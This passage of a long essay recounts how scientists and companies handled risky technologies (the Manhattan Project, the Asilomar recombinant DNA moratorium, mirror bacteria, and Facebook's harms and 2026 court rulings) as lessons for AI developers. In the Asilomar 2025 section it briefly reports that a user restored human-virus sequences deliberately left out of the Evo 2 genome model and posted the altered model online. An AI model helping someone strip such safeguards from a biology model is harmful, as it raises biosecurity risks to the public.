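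Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left the report with an assistant. Compton attached a note objecting that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like. Historians do not know whether Stimson read the report. Military censors later inked out some of its sentences.

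On 16 June the Interim Committee's scientific panel gave its own advice. Its members were Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, the physicist who ran Berkeley's radiation laboratory. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the panel acknowledged that some fellow scientists wanted a demonstration, but could propose none that was likely to end the war. It saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems the bomb presented. The panel made this modest disclaimer after giving an opinion on those same problems, and that opinion supported what the Interim Committee had already decided.

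The panel did advise the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to invite suggestions for cooperation. Bohr would have welcomed this proposal. On 21 June the Interim Committee agreed that Truman should raise the subject with Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July. Truman only remarked to Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Oppenheimer wrote that this was "carrying casualness rather far".

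### Szilard's petition

Szilard had done as much as anyone to start the project. He had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he wrote the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the American government to work on the bomb. In the spring of 1945 he took a memorandum about the bomb's dangers to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. Byrnes refused to show it to Truman.

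On 17 July, the day after the Trinity test, Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. They wrote in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) that the danger of a German atomic attack, which had justified the work, had ended with Germany's defeat. They also warned that a nation that used the bomb first might open the door to "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

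The Army's secrecy rules limited who could sign the petition, because many of the project's workers did not know that they were building a bomb. People at the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, signed it until military authorities stopped it circulating. Teller meant to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists should not apply political pressure. Teller testified against Oppenheimer in 1954, so his account of the conversation may not be fully reliable.

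Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and Nichols passed it to Groves. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant there filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before Hiroshima. Groves had also been looking for evidence against Szilard. On 4 July, while Szilard was circulating an earlier draft, Groves wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser to ask about a meeting with Szilard (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*).

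Several of the bomb's builders thought about its consequences, and some predicted the arms race accurately, but they had very little influence. In 1942, Oppenheimer took Teller's worry about the atmosphere to Compton almost at once. Any physicist in the room could check the answer, and nobody stood to gain from getting it wrong. The Chicago scientists raised a question that no calculation could settle, and they wrote after the government had spent nearly $2 billion, to officials who had already made their recommendation.

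### Reasons to go on, and one man who stopped

The officials had serious reasons for wanting to use the bomb. Until Germany surrendered in May 1945, the scientists feared that Hitler would get one first, which Franck and colleagues named as their main motive for starting the work. The war with Japan continued, and Teaching American History's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* notes that Allied military leaders thought only an invasion could force an unconditional surrender. Japan had fought on after one night of bombing in March burned nearly 16 square miles of Tokyo and killed 90,000 people. Anyone who proposed a demonstration had to explain why an explosion on an empty island would do more to persuade Japan to surrender. The demonstration might also have failed, and the Army expected to have only two bombs ready by early August.

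Historians still disagree about whether Japan would have surrendered soon without the atomic bomb, particularly once the Soviet Union had entered the war or if the Allies had promised to let Japan keep its emperor. The officials who decided to use the bomb could not know. History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* names General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, as the only high-level official who recorded doubts before Hiroshima about using the bomb on cities.

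Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined the project because he feared a German bomb. By his later account, he was shocked in March 1944 to hear Groves say over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and he asked to leave. The security services suspected him of spying, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was going. He left at the end of 1944 and later won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons.

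Rotblat recalled that his colleagues stayed for several reasons. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work and wanted to leave the debate until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives or feared for their careers. His departure did not slow the project, and it could not start an argument because he kept silent.

### "Technically sweet"

Oppenheimer's best-known remark on the subject was about the hydrogen bomb, and he made it at a 1954 hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance. In 1949 he had led a committee of advisers who opposed building the bomb. He had also signed an annex saying that the United States should never produce one, as his questioner pointed out in an exchange reprinted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. The design available in 1949 was poor, and Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* describes how it looked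 less and less promising during 1950. By 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a much better one.

Oppenheimer explained why his committee would have written differently in 1949 if it had known about the new design. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, and people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). He said it had been the same with the atomic bomb. He did not think anybody had opposed making it, and he recalled some debates about what to do with it after it was made.

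Oppenheimer's remark may be right about the mood at Los Alamos, which he was in a good position to know, but it is too simple as history. Bohr was pressing his case more than a year before Trinity, Rotblat had left by the time of the test, and Franck's committee reported five weeks before it. The remark also omits the fear of Germany, without which many of these scientists would never have started. It better fits the period after Germany's defeat, when their original reason had gone but nearly everyone kept working.

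*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion article published by Common Dreams in December 2026, calls the Manhattan Project a cautionary tale for AI developers. It concludes that scientists have considerable influence and a matching moral and political responsibility. The responsibility is easier to show than the influence, because the scientists of 1945 could refuse to work, but once the bomb existed the government decided everything else, and the scientists' warnings were secret.

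The heads of AI companies are in a stronger position than Szilard was. They choose when to release a product and can warn the public freely, even if some also argue that rivals would build the same thing first. But their forecasting problem is harder, because they have to predict what millions of customers will do with a product that has no fixed purpose. Franck and colleagues only had to predict how a few governments would respond to one weapon with an obvious purpose.

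## Recombinant DNA, 1973–1976: researchers who stopped first

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that bacteria produce. One of these enzymes, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. To get a new gene into a bacterium, researchers joined the gene to a vector, a piece of DNA that the bacterium would copy. A common vector was a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria sometimes pass to one another.

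Unlike the scientists who built the atomic bomb, molecular biologists controlled their own experiments, and in 1974 they postponed some before anyone had evidence of harm. They assessed risks to public safety, mainly that altered microbes would infect people or give them cancer.

### The experiment Paul Berg put off

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The virus had contaminated some early polio vaccine, and nobody knew whether it could cause cancer in people. Berg's group planned to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid that could copy itself inside *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, would then put the joined molecule into *E. coli* to make many copies of the viral genes.

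Mertz described the plan at a summer course in June 1971. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed that gut bacteria might spread tumour genes among people, and telephoned Berg to object. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Berg asked other scientists for their opinions and postponed the *E. coli* step later that year. Donald Fredrickson closely witnessed what followed as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research.

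Berg's group still made the joined molecule in a test tube. In 1972 Mertz helped find a much easier way to make such molecules, but she sterilised hers instead of testing whether bacteria would copy them (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). After a conference on tumour viruses in January 1973, Berg had his staff's blood tested. Everyone in the laboratory had antibodies to SV40, so they had already been exposed to the virus, though nobody was ill.

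### From a letter to a moratorium

In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, the biochemist Herbert Boyer reported that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and that *E. coli* had copied the result. "Now we can combine any DNA," someone in the audience said. Two younger researchers asked to discuss the hazards, and the next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. In their published letter, they asked for a study but did not ask anyone to stop work.

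By October, Boyer, Cohen and another of Berg's students, John Morrow, had copied frog DNA in *E. coli*, so the method clearly worked across distant species. The Academy asked Berg to lead its committee, which met for one day in April 1974 and went further than the Gordon letter. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), published that July, the members asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

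- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have;
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

The 11 signers, who included Boyer and Cohen, asked researchers to think carefully before joining animal DNA to plasmids, but not to stop. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee to oversee tests of the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

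### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Sixteen journalists attended, on condition that they published nothing until the meeting was over.

By Fredrickson's account, the meeting came close to failing. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the July letter but now wanted the moratorium lifted without broad restrictions. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, refused to agree with the rest of his working group that most work with animal viruses could resume before safer vectors existed. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists how courts might treat them if a laboratory worker fell ill, and suggested that the US labour secretary might end up writing their rules. The lawyers' warnings made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

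The organisers spent that night drafting a statement. The next day nearly everyone voted for it, and four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against. A day later the new NIH advisory committee adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### Matching containment to risk

Berg and four other organisers set out the rules in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The main principle was that experiments that might be more dangerous should have stronger barriers around them. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses weakened bacteria and vectors that cannot survive outside it, an approach the biologist Sydney Brenner championed at the meeting.

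| Risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Creates a new type of organism that is unlikely to be much more harmful than the original | No sucking up liquids by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that produces airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Might produce an organism that could cause significant disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened hosts and vectors |
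| High | The disease or damage could be severe | Airlocks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts and vectors |

Two barriers can be far safer than one. For example, if bacteria escape in one experiment in a thousand and survive outside in one escape in ten thousand, both failures will happen in only one experiment in ten million, provided they are independent. The calculation fails if someone uses an ordinary strain by mistake, or if the weakened strain is hardier than its makers think, so the Asilomar statement told researchers to test their weakened strains rigorously.

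For example, a biologist who wanted to copy random pieces of monkey DNA in *E. coli* needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host, because warm-blooded animals, and primates especially, are more likely than other organisms to carry hidden viruses that could harm people. After identifying exactly what a piece contained, the biologist could work with it under looser rules. The same experiment with frog DNA needed only a low-risk laboratory, with the safest host available. The statement ruled out some experiments for the time being, including copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

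The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They numbered the levels of physical containment P1 to P4, graded biological containment separately, and were stricter than the Asilomar rules, according to the official notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Copying the natural human insulin gene, for example, required a P4 laboratory. To get round this requirement, Genentech, the company Boyer co-founded that year, had chemists build an insulin gene from scratch. This method was also safer, because a gene built to a known design cannot contain a hidden virus.

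The guidelines were not law, but agencies could enforce them on researchers who received federal money (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Fredrickson preferred this arrangement because he could revise guidelines more easily than a statute. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on the subject between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued to stop the research until the NIH had completed an environmental impact statement. The NIH finished the statement in October 1977, 16 months after issuing the guidelines that the statement was meant to assess.

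### How the rules were relaxed

Scientists at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth concluded that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut microbe. Biologists also discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria cannot edit introns out, so they could rarely make a working protein from a natural animal gene. In January 1979 the NIH eased the rules for *E. coli* and gave universities more responsibility for enforcing them. Three decades of research have not accidentally produced a new epidemic microbe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

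The makers of leaded petrol had also pointed to a record without confirmed harm, but the biologists had better evidence because they had studied the steps by which harm would have to occur. A dangerous gene would have to work inside the bacterium, and the bacterium would have to survive in the gut or pass the gene on. Researchers could learn some of this only by doing the experiments they were worried about, so containment was more useful to them than a longer ban.

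In hindsight, the moratorium probably prevented little harm. Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by what scientists learned later, and he is right that the signers could not have known how the evidence would turn out. They put off certain experiments for several months to guard against a danger that might have been impossible to contain once it had spread.

### Why the pause held

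Researchers everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The field was small, and several of the people best able to do the forbidden experiments had signed the letter. Most of the work depended on public grants, many from the NIH. No company had a product to delay, whereas the AI companies that paused some of their work in 2026 did. The request was also modest. It covered two types of experiment and lasted seven months, and everyone knew it would be reconsidered at a meeting.

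Compliance became less reliable once there was money to be made. According to Yi, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified while racing to copy the rat insulin gene in early 1977. They learned of the breach on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria for weeks before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

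### What the organisers left out

Berg chose the Asilomar participants, nearly all of whom worked on recombinant DNA or in closely related fields. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control of the research, but decided against it. Science for the People, an activist group Signer belonged to, sent an open letter calling for public participation, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff later objected that the NIH had a conflict of interest because it both funded and regulated the research.

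David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and biological weapons in his opening remarks. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, reports that one working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military use. The organisers left this out, and Baltimore explained that participants disagreed about whether limits on research violated the right to free inquiry. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA.

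The conference did not discuss commerce either. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety talks. This omission is hard to defend, because participants voted on rules without knowing that some of their colleagues' work might soon be worth a lot of money.

Defenders of the narrow agenda usually say that it made agreement possible. Baltimore thought that questions of ethics and politics would obscure the technical ones. Berg had seen this happen in 1971 at a summer school in Sicily, where about eighty people argued about the ethics of his experiment until midnight and he could hardly raise the health hazards. At Asilomar, the scientists nearly ran out of time even for containment. As for weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty, came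 into force a month after the meeting. A US arms control official told Baltimore that the treaty already covered new kinds of biological weapon, but the Soviet programme continued despite it.

This defence explains the agenda of one short meeting better than it justifies excluding the public from later decisions. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated hearing on a ban that would have covered Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Xconomy, *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, 2015). The city eventually chose local oversight instead. Scheffler argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry operate there. When the US health secretary added lay members to the NIH committee in 1978, Fredrickson feared that they would not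 understand the science, but he later supported the change.

The Human Genome Project, the international effort begun in 1990 to read all of human DNA, funded research on some of the subjects that Asilomar had left out. Watson, the first director of the American effort, set aside a few per cent of its budget for a programme on ethical, legal and social questions, such as genetic privacy and discrimination by insurers. Critics complained that the programme paid for studies but had no power over decisions by the project or the government.

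### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses only one form of its main building blocks. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to efforts to create "mirror bacteria" built from the opposite forms, and published a 299-page technical report to support their case (Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*). Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. The bacteria would also have few natural predators, and might spread through people, animals and plants.

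According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and they believed that nobody was still trying to make mirror bacteria. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites scientists who think mirror life is more than ten years away. The 38 therefore made their call at a much earlier stage than Berg's committee, which acted when several groups were ready to start. But the biologists of the 1970s could plan to resume work in sealed laboratories and learn from it. Opponents of mirror life do not want anyone to create the organism, so they have to base their case on separate molecules and ordinary microbes.

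Scientists discussed the risks of mirror life in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester later that year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could lead to regulation. In February 2026 the World Health Organization advised continuing research on useful mirror molecules while ruling out organisms that can reproduce, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). ECOticias also reports that a UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two American philanthropic funders have refused to pay for such work. These steps are advice and funding decisions, not yet law. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built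 several of the necessary parts (BBC Science Focus).

### The anniversary meeting of 2025

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the fiftieth anniversary. They published 27 "entreaties" rather than a single statement, each with the support of at least a tenth of the participants, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. An entreaty may therefore represent only a minority view. One condemned biological weapons, which Baltimore had ruled out as a subject in 1975. Campaigners and academics also revived the old complaint about who gets to decide, arguing in an open statement that scientists must not regulate themselves (GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025)).

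Another entreaty, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, concerns AI tools that design molecules and genomes. It proposes screening orders for biological molecules with methods that would catch dangerous designs nobody has seen before. It also suggests setting levels of access to AI models according to their risk, modeled on laboratory safety levels, but cautions that these would not be enough without other safeguards. According to Rice University, the developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out the sequences of viruses known to infect humans. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had put the missing data back and posted the altered model online.

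## Facebook, 2004–2026: effects measured after billions had joined

Mark Zuckerberg, then 19, opened the website TheFacebook to his fellow Harvard students on 4 February 2004. He added other universities over the next two years, and opened the site to American high-school students in 2005 and to anyone aged 13 or over with an email address in September 2006. The site passed a billion monthly users in 2012, the year the company bought the photo-sharing app Instagram. The company renamed itself Meta in 2021.

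Of the four earlier technologies, Facebook is the most like a chatbot. Supplying software to another million people costs very little, and engineers can change it every day while people use it. Collingridge might have expected such a product to be easy to control, since its makers can withdraw a bad feature in an afternoon. Facebook's engineers constantly learned from how people used the product, but mostly they learned how to get people to use it more.

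### How an A/B test works

In an A/B test, engineers randomly give some users the existing version of a feature (A) and others a new version (B). After a week or two, they compare the two groups' averages. Because users were assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the new version.

Suppose people spend an average of 60 minutes a day on an app, with a standard deviation (the typical spread between people) of 60 minutes. To reliably detect a difference of δ, an experimenter needs about 16σ²/δ² people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation. Detecting a change of 1 per cent, or 0.6 minutes, therefore takes about 160,000 people per group. On a network with a billion users, both groups together make up about one user in 3,000, so the company can run many such tests at once.

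The engineers' findings depend on what they choose to compare. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes an internal Meta presentation from May 2020 in which arrows run from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in another case that the company's designers focused on how often and for how long people used its products (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

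For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed how many cheerful or gloomy posts 689,003 users saw and counted the emotional words in their own posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) that people who saw fewer cheerful posts used slightly fewer positive words. Many readers were angry that nobody had asked the users' permission.

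### What the comparison misses

Some harms develop too slowly or happen too rarely for a two-week test to detect. If one user in 10,000 suffers a catastrophe each year, a group of 160,000 will have about 0.6 cases in two weeks, too few to tell whether a feature had increased the number. Arvind Narayanan, who testified in New Mexico as an expert on social media algorithms, said that Meta could measure value over the long run instead of relying on "very short-term experiments", as he had found it commonly did.

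Collective harm is harder to detect, even in a long test. Suppose a feature does a person harm *a* when they use it themselves, and harm *b* when everyone around them uses it. If engineers give it to half the users (group B) and withhold it from the rest (group A), people in group B suffer *a* + *b*/2 and people in group A suffer *b*/2, so the difference between the groups is only *a*. After a full launch, everyone suffers *a* + *b*. If a feature did all its damage through other people, *a* would be zero and the test would show no harm. A user whose neighbours believe a false rumour is in danger whichever version he has, and someone who has never joined the network is in neither group.

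Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning whole towns or colleges to a version instead of individuals, and keeping the groups separate for months. This takes longer and leaves far fewer units to compare. AI companies also use A/B tests, including on ChatGPT, and those that assign versions to individual users have the same limits.

### Myanmar: warnings from 2013

Myanmar's military rulers had kept mobile phones scarce. After foreign operators arrived in 2014, the price of a SIM card fell to about $1.50. By 2018 around 18 million people used Facebook, and many hardly distinguished it from the internet. Buddhist nationalists used it to call for violence against Muslims, especially the Rohingya, a mostly stateless minority in the west of the country.

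Reuters reported in August 2018 that people who knew Myanmar had been warning Facebook for years. Aela Callan, an Australian documentary maker, warned a senior Facebook executive in November 2013. In July 2014, a false rape accusation against a Muslim teashop owner spread on the site and helped set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died. In May 2015, David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters and compared the site's possible role in Myanmar to radio's role in the Rwandan genocide.

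At the start of 2015, according to Reuters, two of the people reviewing problem posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. The company had no staff in Myanmar. Its engineers could not have found this danger by comparing two versions of the site, but people there had described it to them. Hiring more reviewers would have cost very little compared with the company's profits.

On 25 August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. A year later, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate and called for senior generals to be investigated for genocide. It described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and its response as "slow and ineffective". On the day the report was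 published, Facebook removed the army commander's account and other accounts and pages that together had almost 12 million followers.

The mission did not work out how much of the violence was due to Facebook, and asked for an independent and thorough examination of that question. The army had driven some 200,000 Rohingya out of the country in 1978 without any social network, so it might well have attacked them in 2017 anyway. Facebook gave the generals and their supporters a cheap way to reach most of the country's internet users.

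### The BSR assessment

Facebook commissioned BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to study the platform's effects on human rights in Myanmar. Facebook published the study on 5 November 2018, more than 14 months after the army's campaign began. BSR followed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which ask companies to identify the people their business may harm and to rank the harms by severity. It interviewed about 60 people in Myanmar, as well as Facebook employees. It considered rights to physical safety, free expression, privacy and non-discrimination, among others, and looked ahead to the 2020 election and the likely growth of WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service.

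BSR recommended that Facebook enforce its own rules more strictly, adopt a separate human rights policy, publish data on enforcement in Myanmar, and preserve evidence that could help investigators. Facebook accepted that before 2018 it "weren't doing enough" to stop people using its site to incite violence. By the time it said this, it had raised the number of Burmese-speaking reviewers to about 100. It promised only to look into the human rights policy, which it adopted in 2021.

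BSR produced a competent study of what to do next, but did not measure Facebook's contribution to the violence. Its method did not require waiting for a catastrophe. Its staff could have held most of those interviews in 2014 and would probably have heard what Callan and Madden were already telling the company.

### Students at 775 colleges

Facebook's effect on mental health was much harder to foresee, and some of the best evidence came from how the site first spread. It reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, while many of those colleges were taking part in a regular survey of student health. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined the arrival dates at 775 colleges with about 430,000 survey responses.

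Three economists measured how students' mental health changed when Facebook arrived at their college, and subtracted the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. This removes the effects of lasting differences between colleges and of national trends. Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations on an index of symptoms, which they estimated was about 22 per cent of the effect of losing a job. It worsened more among students who seemed more likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, for example because they were overweight or lived off campus.

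The study compares whole colleges, so its figure includes *b* as well as *a*, since a student who never joined could still feel left out by those who did. The figure is a poor guide to Instagram in 2026 because the Facebook it covers was a much simpler product. For nearly all of the period, Facebook had no news feed or like button, and students used it on computers rather than phones.

### Paying people to leave

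Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested the effects of leaving Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). Shortly before the 2018 midterm elections, they recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and asked how much each would need to be paid to stay off the site for four weeks. From the 1,661 who would accept $102 or less, they randomly chose some and paid them to deactivate their accounts.

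People who were paid to leave Facebook gained about an hour of free time a day. They spent more time with friends and family, knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their overall well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. After the payments ended, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group, so some of them seem to have learned something about their habits that they had not learned in years of ordinary use.

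These participants knew they were giving up Facebook, and some probably expected to feel better without it. Their friends stayed on Facebook, so the experiment measured the effect of one person leaving. Leaving alone could be lonelier, or help less, than if everyone left together.

### Project Mercury

Meta itself ran a smaller study of this kind, which became public in November 2025 when a court unsealed a brief by school districts suing the company. According to the brief, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on Project Mercury, and found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the work without publishing it. Staff had said internally that press coverage of the company had tainted the results. However, one researcher wrote that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison,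 and another compared keeping quiet about the findings to the tobacco industry's silence.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that it showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they gave it up. This is a real weakness, which the 2020 experiment shared, and the study also lasted only a week. These are reasons to run a better study and to publish the weak one with its faults explained. Meta's opponents wrote the brief and chose which messages to quote.

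The company did take part in a much larger experiment with outside academics in the same year. Before the 2020 election, the researchers paid some users to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and compared them with users who stayed off for only the first week. Allcott and colleagues reported the effects on mood five years later, in 2025, from about 35,000 participants. Staying off Facebook for the full six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041.

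### Small averages

Other researchers have also found small average effects. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019). They ran the analysis in thousands of defensible ways to avoid choosing one that gave a convenient result. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being between teenagers, about as much as eating potatoes regularly did. These are correlations, so there might be a harm they don't show, or they might suggest one that doesn't exist. They also combine different uses of technology, such as messaging a friend and scrolling late at night.

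A small average effect can still produce many additional cases. If 10 per cent of a population is above some threshold for serious depression, symptoms follow a bell curve, and everyone gets worse by 0.085 standard deviations, the share above the threshold rises to about 11.6 per cent. Nobody could notice so slight a change in one person, but it adds 16,000 cases per million people, about one in seven of the new total. The average could also be this small if most users were unaffected and a few became much worse.

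As with social media, researchers could see the harm to IQ from leaded petrol only by comparing large groups. But nobody benefited from being exposed to lead, whereas teenagers also get company, news and entertainment from social media. Researchers can learn little about either the gains or the losses from an average of the two.

### What the courts found in 2026

Two juries reached verdicts against Meta in the same week of March 2026. For decades, a federal law called Section 230 had protected internet companies from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs' lawyers in both trials based their cases on what Meta itself had designed or said.

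In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley said that using YouTube and Instagram compulsively from childhood had worsened her depression and body dysmorphia. AP's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) reports that the jurors found both companies knew their design was dangerous, or likely to be, when used by a minor, and failed to warn adequately. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. Two of the twelve jurors consistently disagreed. The jury had to decide only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in Kaley's harm. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and noted that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause.

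Some of the evidence came from Meta's own files. According to one document, to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", and a memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13 (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)). Zuckerberg told the jury that people would not keep using a product if they had a bad experience with it. Using engagement to measure success relies on the same assumption, which is wrong for people who want to stop using a product but cannot.

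The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July (Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). Google, which owns YouTube, filed its own within days (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)).

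The New Mexico case was about the public rather than one user. Its jury counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a trial without a jury, and on 6 August ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance. He ordered it to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment. His findings about what the company knew were specific:

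- An internal report from 2018 described autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "addictive-like".
- Tests in June 2019 found that 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" (adults who seek out children for abuse) were teenagers.
- The May 2020 presentation, drawing on nearly 80 of the company's own studies, explained that teenagers' immature brains made them "very vulnerable" to novelty and reward.
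- In August 2022, researchers estimated that 18.3 per cent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use.

The evidence was weaker on how much illness the risky features cause. Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils to estimate that 26 per cent of those with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. He adjusted for the other influences the survey recorded, but it is hard to tell from a survey taken at one time whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers turn to social media. Meta's experts said that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such harm. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court called their approach too restrictive and relied on the evidence as a whole, including surveys, experiments and clinicians' experience. A court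 may reasonably decide on the balance of such evidence, but its ruling does not settle scientifically whether social media causes the harm.

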